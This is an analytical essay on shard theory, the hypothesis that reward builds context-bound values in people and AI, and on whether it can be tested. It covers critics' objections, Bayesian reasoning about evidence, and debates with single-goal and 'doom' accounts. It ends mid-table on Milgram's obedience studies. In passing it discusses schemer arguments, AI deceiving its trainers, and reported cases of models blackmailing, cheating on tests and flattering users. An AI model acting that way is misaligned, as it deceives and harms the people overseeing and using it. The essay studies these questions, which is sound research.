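# The evidence for shard theory: its critics' charges and what would test it

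## What shard theory claims about how values form

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how values form in people and in AI systems that learn from reward. Its central claim is that reward, over many occasions, builds up many separate influences on decisions, each active only in circumstances like those in which it formed. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), worked out the idea in 2022. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of twelve posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. One of them, "The shard theory of human values", contains the core account.

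Shard theory defines a shard as a set of computations that was strengthened by similar past reinforcement events and that influences decisions in contexts resembling those events. Pope and Turner think neither of two more familiar outcomes should be expected by default. One is a capable agent that is best described as pursuing one fixed objective in all contexts. The other is a system that learns from reward and ends up wanting reward.

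### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an animal or a program learns by observing its situation, acting, and sometimes receiving a reward. For a program, the reward is just a number that the designers' code computes. The learner's policy maps what it observes to the probability of each action it could take. In current AI systems, a neural network computes this mapping, and training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds.

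Rewards often arrive after a long run of activity, so something has to settle which parts of that activity to strengthen. That process is credit assignment. An occasion on which reward strengthens the computations that led to it is a reinforcement event. One of the simplest rules for training a policy looks like this:

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, α the step size, R the reward, and π(a | s) the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that makes the action just taken more likely. For example, a program might have a single weight, the log-odds of grabbing at an object, and grab one time in ten. If it grabs and gets a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of grabbing in that situation to about 21 per cent. If the reward is 0, the weight doesn't change.

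The training rule multiplies a change to the program by the reward. The program need not represent or predict the reward. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope called reward the chisel that shapes a system's values, as distinct from the values themselves. Training with such a rule could still produce a system that seeks reward, but the rule does not build in reward-seeking.

The world model is the learned part of an agent that predicts what will happen. Reward is too sparse to teach an agent much about a complicated world, so the agent learns about the world mostly through self-supervised learning. It predicts its incoming data, compares the prediction with what arrives, and corrects itself. The best-known example is training a language model to predict the next word of a text.

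### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to like juice. At first the baby has a few inborn reflexes and otherwise moves more or less at random. Its hand closes on a pouch that happens to touch it, the pouch ends up in its mouth, and juice lands on its tongue. The sugar activates a reward circuit wired by the baby's genes, and credit assignment strengthens whatever computations had just been steering the baby.

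The credit assignment can be very crude. In his 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, David Udell replaces the juice with a lollipop and guesses that the rule is to strengthen everything that ran in the last thirty seconds, minus whatever was already running just before. This rule strengthens a useful computation, such as reaching for a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field, but also any twitch that occurred in the same half-minute. Over many repetitions, reaching keeps leading to sugar and gains strength each time, while the twitch leads to sugar no more often than chance and becomes a tic at most.

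Computations then become connected. In Udell's version, if crying happens to bring the lollipop within reach, both crying and reaching grow stronger. In the 2024 retelling *shard theory is it true for humans*, the baby similarly learns to grab at a juice pouch, then to move around to find it, then to model where it might be.

That last step depends on the world model. While reward has been strengthening the baby's reaching, prediction has been teaching the baby that pouches still exist when out of sight. A computation that uses this knowledge can lead to juice even when the pouch is behind the baby, unlike one that responds only to a patch of colour. The computation that uses this knowledge therefore gets more reinforcement, and in time the baby's juice-shard responds to juice as the world model represents it. Udell points out that a shard can respond only to things that the network represents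 somewhere, so a baby cannot come to value something it has no concept of.

Later the child can consider a plan before acting on it. When the juice-shard is active, it raises the probability of plans that, according to the world model, end in drinking juice, and it may lower the probability of plans that do not. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. Other shards, for toys or for the company of adults, push towards other plans at the same time. A small shard does no planning and may be just a trigger with a fixed response, while a large one, assembled from many smaller ones, may behave more like an agent. The account does not specify how the planner weighs the bids against one another.

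Shard theory holds that the baby comes to like juice, rather than reward itself, because its decisions at each early reinforcement event depended on pouches, hands and mouths. The baby didn't know it had a reward circuit, so credit assignment had no thought about reward to strengthen. By the time the child has grown up and learned that such circuits exist, the juice-shard is already in place and favours plans that lead to juice. It doesn't support a plan to stimulate the circuit directly, without any juice. However, someone who eats because of the thought "this will feel rewarding" would have that thought strengthened too, and could gradually come to care about reward as such. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in trained AI systems.

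Shard theory explains less bodily likings in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from Turner's research centre, CHAI, gives friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, a reward circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to meet or telling a joke. This produces a "friendship-shard" that inclines the person towards the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

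Shard theory takes a position on an older puzzle about what plays the part of reward in people. De Font Reaulx, in lecture slides on reward in natural agents, sets out two requirements: it should be simple enough to match innate signals, and it should be what the agent is trying to achieve. A sugar detector is simple enough, but detecting sugar is a poor candidate for what a person is trying to achieve in life. Pope and Turner keep the simple signal and drop the requirement that the agent be aiming at it.

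### How broad the word "value" is here

Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decisions. This is much broader than ordinary usage, since it includes a toddler's habit of reaching for a juice pouch as well as an adult's commitment to honesty.

Pope told AXRP that shards affect both which plans come to mind and how a person ranks them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think first of a fire crew carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her corpse clear, although that too would get her out. Filan, the interviewer, asked whether the same shard could have both effects. Pope declined to answer, saying that no evidence favoured one way of dividing things up over another.

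He also gave a test for values in the narrower, everyday sense, which is whether people endorse the influence in themselves and each other. Most programmers would accept a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but few would accept one that made them stop caring about being a good person. The breadth of the official definition matters for the evidence because it is easy to show that people have many habits triggered by particular settings, but harder to show that the commitments they would refuse to give up have the same structure.

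The context that activates a shard can also be internal. In Pope's example, a shard activates when someone notices their thoughts turning rude, and it pushes the next thought in a kinder direction. With shards like this, the theory can cover reflection and self-control, but it becomes harder to check by observation.

Bargaining between shards also brings the theory closer to its rival, the single-goal account. Udell's overview presents shards as the form that a utility function (a ranking of all possible outcomes) takes in an agent with limited computing power, and suggests that shards which bargained perfectly would together look much like a single maximiser. Pope told AXRP that he once expected shards to make every worthwhile bargain, but had come to doubt it because they would have to forecast every context the agent will ever meet, and the computation this requires probably grows exponentially.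 So part of the dispute between the two accounts is about how far a capable agent's values will have merged.

### Three assumptions about the brain

The account of human values rests on three assumptions.

- **Learning from scratch.** The detailed wiring of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most perception and planning, starts out roughly random, and learning sets it.
- **Self-supervised prediction.** The brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects itself when it is wrong. This builds the world model.
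- **Reinforcement learning.** The genes specify simple reward circuits, for sugar on the tongue and the like, and reward strengthens the computations that came before it.

When Filan read these back to him on AXRP, Pope accepted them with qualifications. He said that genes do give the cortex a structure at birth, but that this structure carries little information about behaviour, and that regions differ, with the prefrontal cortex among the least prepared. He counted the heartbeat as inborn, and probably the flinch from pain and infants' tendency to look at faces. He described the world model as predicting the state of the body as well as the outside world, at several timescales at once. He also said that learned signals can come to act as rewards, as inborn ones do. For example, a dog that always hears a certain sound before a treat eventually finds the sound rewarding. He thought prediction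 and reinforcement made up most but not all of human learning, and named the layout of the brain and the noise in its neurons among the other factors.

The assumptions support one another. If the cortex learns its concepts, genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent juice, let alone friendship or honesty, so they cannot directly wire in a liking for those things. They can instead reward a crude sensory sign such as sweetness and leave the rest to learning. A brain born with many such concepts would not need the route that Pope and Turner describe. The evidence on whether brains are born with them comes from neuroscience and genetics, and it is contested.

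### From people to AI systems

The name "shard theory" covers both a theory of human values and a research programme about AI. On the Alignment Forum's reference page, Udell and Noosphere89 define it as the research programme, which studies how training variables relate to the values that trained agents learn. In his overview, Udell describes the goal as predicting which values a given reward schedule will produce. He wrote that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out", but thought it worth making because the competing accounts also had little support.

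Shard theory extends its account of human values to AI because designers often train AI systems by reinforcement too, so the same process might be at work. Either the human or the AI account could fail without the other. A neural network that starts from random weights learns from scratch by construction, even if the cortex does not. The theory could also be right about children but wrong about an AI system that is trained on much of the internet's text before it receives its first reward.

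Pope gave another reason for starting from people on AXRP, where he compared two ways of copying a painting. A photograph captures the colours better than any human copyist could, but a person who repaints the picture also roughly reproduces the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, which nobody thought to specify. Since no one can write out human values in full, he would rather have AI systems acquire values by a process like the human one. This is a motive for the research but not evidence that the theory is true.

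### Knowledge, goals and the "goal slot"

Much writing about dangerous AI treats what a system knows and what it wants as separate parts. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on AI systems that might deceive their makers, noted that some analyses describe a model as if it had a "goal-achieving engine" that pursues whatever goal is in its "goal slot". Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope quote this description in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) in order to attack it. They are responding to the argument that training will more likely produce a schemer, which behaves well in training for ulterior reasons, than a system that behaves well sincerely, because many more possible goals lead to scheming. Belrose and Pope hold that such counting is unsound in any case, and that it looks plausible because people imagine a slot that any goal could fill.

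In the juice example, no separate component holds the baby's goal. The baby's concept of juice and its tendency to steer towards juice develop together, and the baby becomes good at finding juice in particular. If someone could swap in a different goal, much of that competence would be useless. Belrose and Pope, drawing on Beren Millidge, add that keeping a goal fully separate is inefficient, because the system has to store information that might serve any goal and can't use the shortcuts that come from specialising. Training for performance should therefore tend to mix the goal with the rest of the system. In the AXRP interview, Pope went further and doubted, though not strongly, that there is any method of pointing an AI at an arbitrary goal.

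The efficiency argument is weakest for systems trained on a very wide range of tasks, because their training rewards generality. A language model that takes up whatever task a user types already has something like a slot for goals. But its willingness to follow instructions comes from training rather than from anything the user typed.

If Pope and Turner are right that an agent forms many values, some could be good even if others are bad, whereas an error in a single goal could spoil everything the agent does. Udell argued that even a few human-like shards would then represent people inside the system and bargain for part of the outcome. This would require those shards to keep their influence as the system becomes more capable, which the juice story does not guarantee.

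Critics say that shard theory draws its support from introspection, whose literal results Pope himself told AXRP not to trust. They also say that it extends claims about brains to artificial networks based on a loose analogy, and that it makes few predictions that could fail, partly because Pope and Turner gave no procedure for finding the shards in a given brain or network.

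## Whether the theory is stated precisely enough to be wrong

Several of shard theory's critics like its general picture but can't tell what evidence would show it to be false. Jacy Reese Anthis, a researcher who read the early posts, was used to theories that generalise about data and that new data could contradict. Such theories are usually stated early on, in a sentence, a list or an equation. He found shard theory closer to a language, like the notation and diagrams that statisticians developed for writing down claims about cause and effect. People can use those tools to state causal theories clearly without believing any particular one.

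Anthis thought that "value", in its dictionary sense, could replace "shard" in shard theory's main statement with little loss. Two of the other central arguments don't use "shard" at all. He divided the project into a hunch, a question, a theory of human values that partly answers the question, and a hoped-for set of lessons for AI. Only the theory of human values could be right or wrong in the ordinary sense, and he thought Pope and Turner had just begun to work out its details.

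### No procedure for finding a shard

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside Pope and Turner's group, condensed shard theory into nine theses in December 2022. He found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for picking out an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He wrote that he was unsure how to identify one in a neural network, or even in himself.

The official definition doesn't settle how many shards an agent has, because it groups computations by how similar the past reinforcement events were without saying how similar they must be. A baby that has drunk juice from a pouch, a cup and a bottle could count as having one juice-shard, three, or a single shard for all drinks. The grouping could even be fine enough to give every past drink its own shard, or coarse enough to treat the whole baby as one shard. Until someone specifies the required similarity, no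 observation can contradict the claim that an agent has many shards.

The account of bidding also leaves open how the planner weighs the bids. If a child picks a toy over juice, a shard theorist can say that the toy-shard made the stronger bid. But if the choice is the only evidence of the bid's strength, this just redescribes the choice. A test would need to measure the bids separately, before the child chooses.

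On AXRP, Filan asked Pope what the theory implies about human values. Pope answered that they are "ensemble-y", more like negotiated coalitions than single final objectives. His main lesson was that a simple learning process can produce very complicated values. His answer rules out a person who acts only for one simple aim, such as money, but hardly anyone thinks that people are like that.

### How much of the core claim is true by definition

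Leon Lang, in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, went through shard theory piece by piece and marked where he agreed. He had trouble getting testable predictions out of the core claim, that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, for systems trained by policy gradients. Policy gradients are the family of methods that includes the simple training rule given earlier. For a small step under that rule, the log-probability of the same action in the same situation changes by about

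∇ log π(a | s) · Δθ = α · R · |∇ log π(a | s)|²

The squared length on the right is never negative, so a positive reward cannot make the action less likely. If an experimenter finds that the action became less likely, the program has a bug or the step was too large. This is why Lang called the prediction "somewhat tautological".

He also pointed out that training can strengthen a useless action that happens to come just before a reward, like the baby's twitch. In his version of the definition, a shard contains only computations that were useful for getting reward. Some of a trained agent's computations therefore belong to shards and some don't, and naming the useful ones predicts nothing about the agent. As he put it, "Definitions do not constitute theorems." The same statement has more content when applied to people, because nobody knows for certain that the brain learns by a rule like this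 one.

The algebra leaves open what happens in other situations. After a reward in situation s, the log-probability of the same action in a different situation s′ changes by about

α · R · ∇ log π(a | s′) · ∇ log π(a | s)

This product can be large, zero or negative. If it is large, a reward for grabbing a pouch in the kitchen also makes the baby more likely to grab one in the garden. If it is zero, the reward changes nothing in the garden. One way to make "context-triggered" more precise is to read it as the claim that the product is large for situations that resemble the original one and close to zero elsewhere. Researchers can compute the product for a network, but they would have to say beforehand which situations count as similar. Otherwise they could explain any pattern they found by saying that the network represents the affected situations as similar.

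Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt by comparing the account to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In his sketch, one part of a network encodes the situation, a second proposes actions, and a third, the value function, learns from sparse reward to estimate how good the situation is. Shard theory appears to replace the value function with a collection of shards. But neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts, so Roger asked what shards predict that "the value function is a neural network" does not. Shard theory could turn out false only if it is a claim about which kind of network forms, and Roger also asked whether it is that or a way to describe any network in human terms.

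Some readers thought shard theory just renamed what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of heuristics. Turner replied that he takes the usual assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, while shard theory concerns heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. This is a real difference, but it concerns the stage of development that the posts describe least. They only sketch how reflexes, such as grabbing a visible pouch, turn into shards that plan and bargain.

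### A version that someone could measure

Beren Millidge, in *an ml interpretation of shard theory*, turns the idea into a claim about how networks are organised. He reads shards as loosely coupled subnetworks, each producing some behaviour that reward has reinforced. A subnetwork becomes more active the more the present situation resembles those that led to reward. The active subnetworks then compete in the network's last step, which turns scores into action probabilities.

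Millidge describes two other ways a network could work. It could first determine what the situation calls for and then compute only that action, so any competition would be between interpretations of the situation. Or it could be one tangled circuit, with every reward adjusting nearly all of it.

An experiment could distinguish separate circuits from a tangled one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained agent goes for juice in 90 per cent of trials, and researchers switch off what they believe is its juice circuit. If the agent then goes for juice in 20 per cent of trials, and no other behaviour changes by more than two percentage points, the circuit is separate. If juice-seeking falls to 60 per cent and every other behaviour falls by about as much, it is not separate. The researchers would need to find the circuit using one set of situations, test it on another, and decide in advance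 how much damage to other behaviours they would tolerate.

Millidge found the evidence mixed. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, curve detectors feed fur detectors, which feed dog detectors, and each feature draws on many features below it. In transformers, the kind of network behind language models, researchers have found more self-contained circuits, such as one that continues a repeated pattern. He cautioned that researchers understood transformers less well than InceptionV1, and he knew of almost no studies of the inner workings of large networks trained by policy gradients. His examples show that a network could plausibly be organised either as layers of shared features or as more self-contained circuits, though none of the circuits he mentions is a value.

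Millidge's definition is more precise, but it narrows the claim by requiring separable parts. A network could behave very differently in different contexts without having any. Pope and Turner's definition requires only "a set of computations", so a defender could say that such a network has shards too. Unless the defender accepts Millidge's definition before the experiment, finding no separable parts would refute only Millidge's version.

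Millidge also remarked that much of shard theory resembles behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains actions by past conditioning instead of inner states. A defender replied that behaviourism is wrong and that shard theory differs from it in important ways. One difference is that shards are computations inside the agent. Two agents could behave identically even if only one had separable circuits, so behaviour alone cannot confirm Millidge's version of the theory.

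### How far an observation should move anyone

A correct prediction is weak evidence for shard theory if a rival theory made the same observation almost as likely. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose someone considers shard theory and a rival equally likely. They then observe that people act differently at work and at home. If shard theory gives this a probability of 0.9 and the rival gives it 0.8, the new probability of shard theory is

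0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The person has gone from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose they observe something to which shard theory gave 0.7 and the rival 0.1. The new probability is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 0.88

Shard theory predicted the second observation with less confidence than the first, but the second is much stronger evidence for shard theory because the rival theory made it unlikely. It would take 17 independent observations like the first to provide as much evidence as one like the second. So how strongly a fact supports shard theory depends on how well the rival predicts it, as well as how well shard theory does.

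A failed prediction can count against shard theory even when a rival theory shares it. Both theories predict that people act differently at work and at home, but the probability that people act the same is 0.1 under shard theory and 0.2 under the rival. If people turned out to act the same in both places, the probability of shard theory would fall from 50 to 33 per cent.

A vague theory also gains less support from fitting the evidence. If it fits ten possible outcomes equally well, it can give each of them a probability of only 0.1. If a rival gave 0.5 to the outcome that occurs, the odds shift by a factor of five in the rival's favour, even though the vague theory can also "explain" the result. People seldom write the 0.1 down, and once they know what happened, they can easily believe that their theory would have given it 0.9. A retrodiction therefore usually deserves less weight than a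 prediction recorded beforehand.

### The proponents' answers

When a reader asked for predictions that could fail, the proponents answered that the best way to falsify shard theory is to disprove its assumptions. If the brain did not do reinforcement learning, the argument would fail. If evolution had built most of the mind as specialised modules, shards would probably explain little about human values.

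Showing that these assumptions are false would undermine the theory, but confirming them would not show that shards exist. Steven Byrnes, whose work Pope cites in support of the assumptions, has his own model of the brain, in which a large part learns from scratch and a small inborn part steers it. Confirming that the cortex learns from scratch would support his model as much as shard theory. The assumptions are even less of a test in AI systems, which satisfy them by design whether or not training produces anything like a shard.

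The assumptions can also be stretched to fit a finding. On AXRP, Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats disliked it and avoided the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, even though nothing good had come out of it before. Pope's explanation is that genes provide a predictor for the taste of salt, the rat learns which things in its surroundings activate that predictor, and an inborn rule makes those things attractive when the body is short of salt.

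That explanation may well be right, but it adds inborn machinery that the story of the baby and the juice did not require, and it was proposed after the result. A reply under the original post counted the salt experiment as a loss for any version of shard theory that has only prediction and reinforcement, because accounts with more hard-wiring had predicted the result more strongly. This stricter scoring is better because the theory cannot get full credit for a result it had to be extended to explain.

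Pope handled other awkward cases in the interview similarly. After he said that high-level reflection rarely shapes food preferences, Filan mentioned being vegan. Pope called this unusual and suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can extend moral concern to animals. When Filan raised the similarity of twins raised apart, Pope said that he expects most traits to be about half genetic and that genes act mainly through the reward circuits. Each answer is plausible, but Pope gave it after hearing the difficulty, so it shows that shard theory can accommodate these facts, not that it predicts them.

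The proponents also accept that shard theory does not rule out wide ranges of values, since a person's shards depend on their history of reinforcement and people value very different things. This is a reasonable defence, because a theory of how values form need not fix which values form. But it should at least predict which values a particular history leads to. Nobody has a full record of a person's history, so a shard theorist can nearly always suggest one that fits. An AI system's developers can record every reward and the situation in which it came, so missing records would not excuse a failure to link histories to values there.

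Turner has conceded that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake, partly for the reasons Anthis gave, and that it had not yet reached the stage of precise predictions. If it is a frame, meaning a way of thinking about training, critics should not fault it for lacking theorems. But its proponents then can't treat each fact it explains well as confirmation, because a frame is not true or false. It should be judged by whether it helps the people who use it. Lang suspected that it does, and thought he had seen at least one person reason much better about alignment after reading Turner's argument about reward. That is thin evidence, and comparing forecasts about new training runs from people who use the frame and people who don't would be more informative.

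Turner has also argued that although the hypothesis is informal, people can still grade the predictions he draws from it, such as those he made about a maze-solving network. That is true, but a correct prediction from loosely stated ideas may reflect the predictor's own judgment as much as the ideas. Another researcher who fully accepted shard theory might have predicted something else. The theory would deserve more of the credit if several people independently derived the same prediction from it.

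Proponents argue that shard theory constrains what to expect, and that nobody can explain just any action by saying that a shard caused it. In well-known experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory attributes this to influences that earlier encounters with authority had strengthened. On this account, it would be surprising if ordinary people became unusually deferential around chihuahuas. The theory does exclude something, then, but so would common sense and any other account in which people learn from experience whom to obey. Evidence of this kind therefore does little to favor shard theory over the alternatives.

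### Separate claims, separate tests

Lang recommended treating shard theory as a collection of related claims and judging each separately. He listed ten main claims, only four of which use the concept of a shard. He agreed fully with two of the ten, tentatively with two more, and took no side on the other six, which include three of the four claims about shards.

Lang deliberately wrote his list before reading Chan's nine theses. The two lists overlap, but only Chan's includes a planner, the claim that values depend heavily on the path of training, and the claim that they depend little on the network's architecture. So two careful readers of the same posts gave different accounts of what the theory contains, and someone who says they accept shard theory needs to say which parts.

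Some items on the lists are judgements about research strategy. Lang advises studying how people acquire values. Chan's eighth thesis is that goal misgeneralisation is not a problem for AI alignment, since developers could learn to shape a system's values directly. Another of his theses, that varying the reward schedule can reliably shape an agent's final values, is a prediction about what researchers will be able to do. The table covers the main claims about how agents work.

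| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it | What a rival account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many influences, each active in its own contexts, drive decisions | Switching off one circuit removes one behaviour and leaves the rest | Switching off any circuit weakens most behaviours | One tangled circuit: the damage spreads |
| Most shards respond to things in the world model, not to raw sensations | The agent looks for juice that it knows is there, without the usual cue | The agent follows the cue even when it knows the juice has gone | Simple habit: the agent follows the cue |
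| Active shards bid for plans | Signals for several plans are present at once, and changing one shifts the choice | The network settles on one aim and computes only that plan | Interpret first, then act: competition ends before planning starts |
| Trained agents do not usually aim at reward | The agent still pursues the old object after learning that reward has moved | The agent switches as soon as it learns where reward now comes from | Reward-seeking: the agent switches |
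| Shards that plan strategically gain control over time | The other shards lose influence as training goes on | Their influence stays level | Single goal: the agent also becomes more unified |
| Values depend strongly on the path of training | The same tasks in a different order leave lasting differences | Different orders lead to the same values | Selection for reward: the differences fade |
| Values depend little on architecture | Different architectures acquire similar values from the same data in the same order | They acquire different values | Built-in biases: the values differ |
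| People learn their complex values during their lives | Complex values follow experience, even among people with similar genes | A complex value appears before any relevant experience | Evolved modules: some complex values need little experience |

Several of these claims have a trivial version and a bold one. For example, nobody disputes that early experience can sometimes determine what an agent learns. A program that assigns no value to untried actions and always takes the action it rates highest will repeat the first rewarded route forever. The bold version is that early experience makes a large, lasting difference to an agent's values under almost all current reinforcement learning methods. Chan doubts this, because training on many tasks should remove peculiar values that reduce the agent's reward.

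He also had evidence against the claim about architecture. When researchers trained small networks to do addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, they learned to represent the numbers as waves. A one-layer transformer used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler network with a comparable number of weights used up to 50. The two architectures had learned different methods for the same task. This does not refute the claim, because methods of addition aren't values, but a shard theorist would have to explain why values should depend less on architecture than methods of addition do.

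Claims can also become narrower when someone tests them against examples. Lang took shard theory to include the claim that reinforcement learning does not, by default, produce "graders", agents that try to maximise an internal evaluation. He pointed to MuZero, a game-playing program that searches for actions it predicts will lead to high value. A sympathetic commenter agreed that some programs train an evaluator and use it to choose moves, but argued that such a program's computations are mostly about the game, such as putting pressure on the opponent's queen, and not about its own evaluator. This narrower claim is more plausible but harder to check, because someone must first determine what a network's computations are about.

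The claim that strategic shards gain control is the hardest to state precisely. In Chan's illustration, each shard gives a score to the action it favours, and the agent's choice depends on the relative scores. If both of two shards give a score of 0, the agent takes each one's favoured action half the time. If reinforcement raises the strategic shard's score to 3 and the other stays at 0, the agent takes the weaker shard's action about 5 per cent of the time. At a score of 6, it does so about once in 400 choices and looks much like an agent with a single goal. Lang's list ends similarly, with shards that negotiate until the agent acts as a coherent maximiser.

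So a shard theorist could count many conflicting influences as confirmation early in training, and one dominant goal as confirmation later. The problem came up again in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, an online discussion from March 2026. One participant thought that shard theory describes fairly well how current language models make decisions, but that it does not rule out later systems becoming maximisers or pursuing reward, which the participant considered the likely result of greater intelligence and reflection. Another had long objected that a strategic shard would eventually take over, then noticed that Chan lists this as part of the theory, and was no longer sure it was an objection. Shard theorists could settle the matter by saying how much training, or what level of ability, should lead to one dominant goal.

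### The same demand on single-goal accounts

Single-goal accounts can be similarly empty. On AXRP, Pope repeated the old objection that anything, even a brick, maximises some utility function. Whatever an agent does, it maximises the function that gives 1 to its exact sequence of actions and 0 to every other sequence.

Pope gave a less artificial case from machine learning. Researchers can sometimes derive an "energy function" for a neural network, and the network's output is always whatever makes that function smallest. The function reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, but Pope said a reader would learn no more about the network's preferences from it than from the weights.

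A single-goal account is testable only if it restricts what the goal can be. The goal might have to concern outcomes in the world, be short enough to write down, and stay the same in every context. An agent that competently pursues different outcomes in different settings, and undoes its own earlier work when the setting changes, would then count heavily against the account.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the account in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is untestable. The book predicts that AI systems built with current methods will have alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those preferences to be complicated, so theirs is not quite a single-goal account, but it shares the assumption that a mature system will pursue whatever it wants relentlessly.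 The paper asks for a theory of training that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. It calls a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

The two sides also disagree about what an AI's present behaviour shows about its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could equally suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that friendliness is weak evidence if both theories predict it, but they then need to name another observation, available before superintelligence, about which the theories make different predictions.

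They do list examples, including models that blackmail people in tests, cheat on programming tasks or flatter users. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the examples fit human-like drives better than alien ones. But their alternative has the same weakness. People have done almost everything at some time, so "human-like drives" could cover nearly any misbehaviour. We can't use the examples to decide between the two views unless each side says in advance how often it expects each behaviour, and in what circumstances.

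A reader who commented on a repost of the essay defended the other side by arguing that many arguments about AI risk are logical, not empirical, and that there are good reasons to think the relevant behaviour will not appear until systems are very capable. If someone can already work out a strategy for deceiving trainers, the reader argued, that is a reason to worry about later models even if current ones can't carry it out. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of examples as proof of safety. It shows that a dangerous system is possible, but how likely training is to produce one depends on facts about training that researchers can study in current systems. If defenders of a single-goal account expect a unified goal to appear only in more capable systems, they too need to say at what level of capability it should appear.

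## Introspection and everyday behaviour as evidence

Pope and Turner's evidence for shard theory in people is mostly familiar behaviour that the theory seems to explain. Their examples all rely on the claim that a shard is most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. In a footnote they give three grounds for this claim: their intuitions about reinforcement learning, "introspective experience", and inference from how people behave. They mention having some theoretical arguments too, but don't present them.

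Pope and Turner are just as frank in other footnotes. They made up their timeline of how a baby builds a world model, and expected many of its details to be wrong. They looked briefly for a citation showing that most people would save a drowning child and didn't find one. They also found none for the idea that killing is easier when the victim is distant and unseen. Few people would dispute either claim, but the examples come from common knowledge, so they are retrodictions. Their value as evidence depends on whether shard theory explains them better than existing psychology does.

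There is good experimental evidence that learned responses depend on context. The 2024 essay *Shard Theory* compares this idea to conditioning, such as Pavlov's dogs learning to salivate at the footsteps of the assistant who fed them. If a rat learns to fear a tone in one box and loses that fear in another, the fear often returns when the rat goes back to the first box. Learning researchers knew about this effect long before 2022. The essay also argues that shard theory neglects top-down influences, which could make what people learn less tied to one setting. The everyday examples therefore need to support the further claim that people's values work like the rat's fear.

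### Helping a nearby child

The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that most people would ruin their expensive shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, though few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. To explain this, Pope and Turner suggest that an inborn circuit rewards the sight of a smile. In their account, people have mostly helped and cheered up children face to face, so the resulting child-shard is most active when a child is in view. They give the same explanation for why people don't offer ten times as much to protect ten times as many children.

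Psychologists already had an explanation based on emotion: a single visible person arouses more feeling than a number does. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one named girl and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger. A 2023 replication with about a thousand participants found essentially no difference, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than it was when the post appeared.

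Singer's two cases differ in more than distance. The person at the pond can see that help will work and that nobody else is there to give it, while the donor can see neither. Someone who simply reasoned about responsibility would also treat the cases differently.

Shard theory's explanation of the drowning-child example is also in tension with its claim that most shards respond to things in the world model, because an adult who reads about a drowning child has that child in their world model. Pope and Turner say that seeing the child activates the shard more strongly than merely knowing about it, but they give no independent measure of how much more.

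Comparing emergency dispatchers with ambulance crews would be a better test, because dispatchers help people, and are thanked, mostly by telephone. If the preference for helping visible victims comes from past reinforcement, it should be weaker in experienced dispatchers than in experienced ambulance crews, but new recruits to the two jobs should not differ. The emotional explanation does not obviously predict this pattern.

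### Making plans with friends

Turner reported that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them, which he attributes to a friendship-shard. In CHAI's summary, the reward comes from a friend's smile, but according to a footnote in the original post, the real reinforcement events probably happen differently.

This example is the weakest of the five because it starts from one man's report about himself. An ordinary explanation also fits: meeting a friend brings that friend to mind, and it is easy to agree on a date when both people are there. One reader replied that almost anything can prompt people to make plans, depending on their personality and chance.

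People also arrange to meet friends because they feel lonely when those friends are absent. A shard theorist could say that loneliness is itself a context in which seeing friends was rewarding. That may be true, but then a friend's presence and absence both activate the shard, and the example no longer supports any particular prediction. A diary study could help if the researchers first recorded where and how each friendship had been rewarding. If shard theory is right, two people who became friends through online games should make more of their plans while playing, even if they now live in the same street.

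### Obedience in Milgram's laboratory

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter ordered them to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied the setup and counted how many volunteers continued to 450 volts.

| Arrangement | Share who went to 450 volts |
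|---|---|
| Learner in another room, heard only when he pounds on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in another room, with audible protests | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer must force the learner's hand onto the shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 21% |
| An apparently ordinary man gives the orders | 20% |
| Two fellow "teachers", also actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
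| Someone else presses the switch while the volunteer does a side task | 92.5% |
| Run-down office building with no visible link to Yale | 47.5% |

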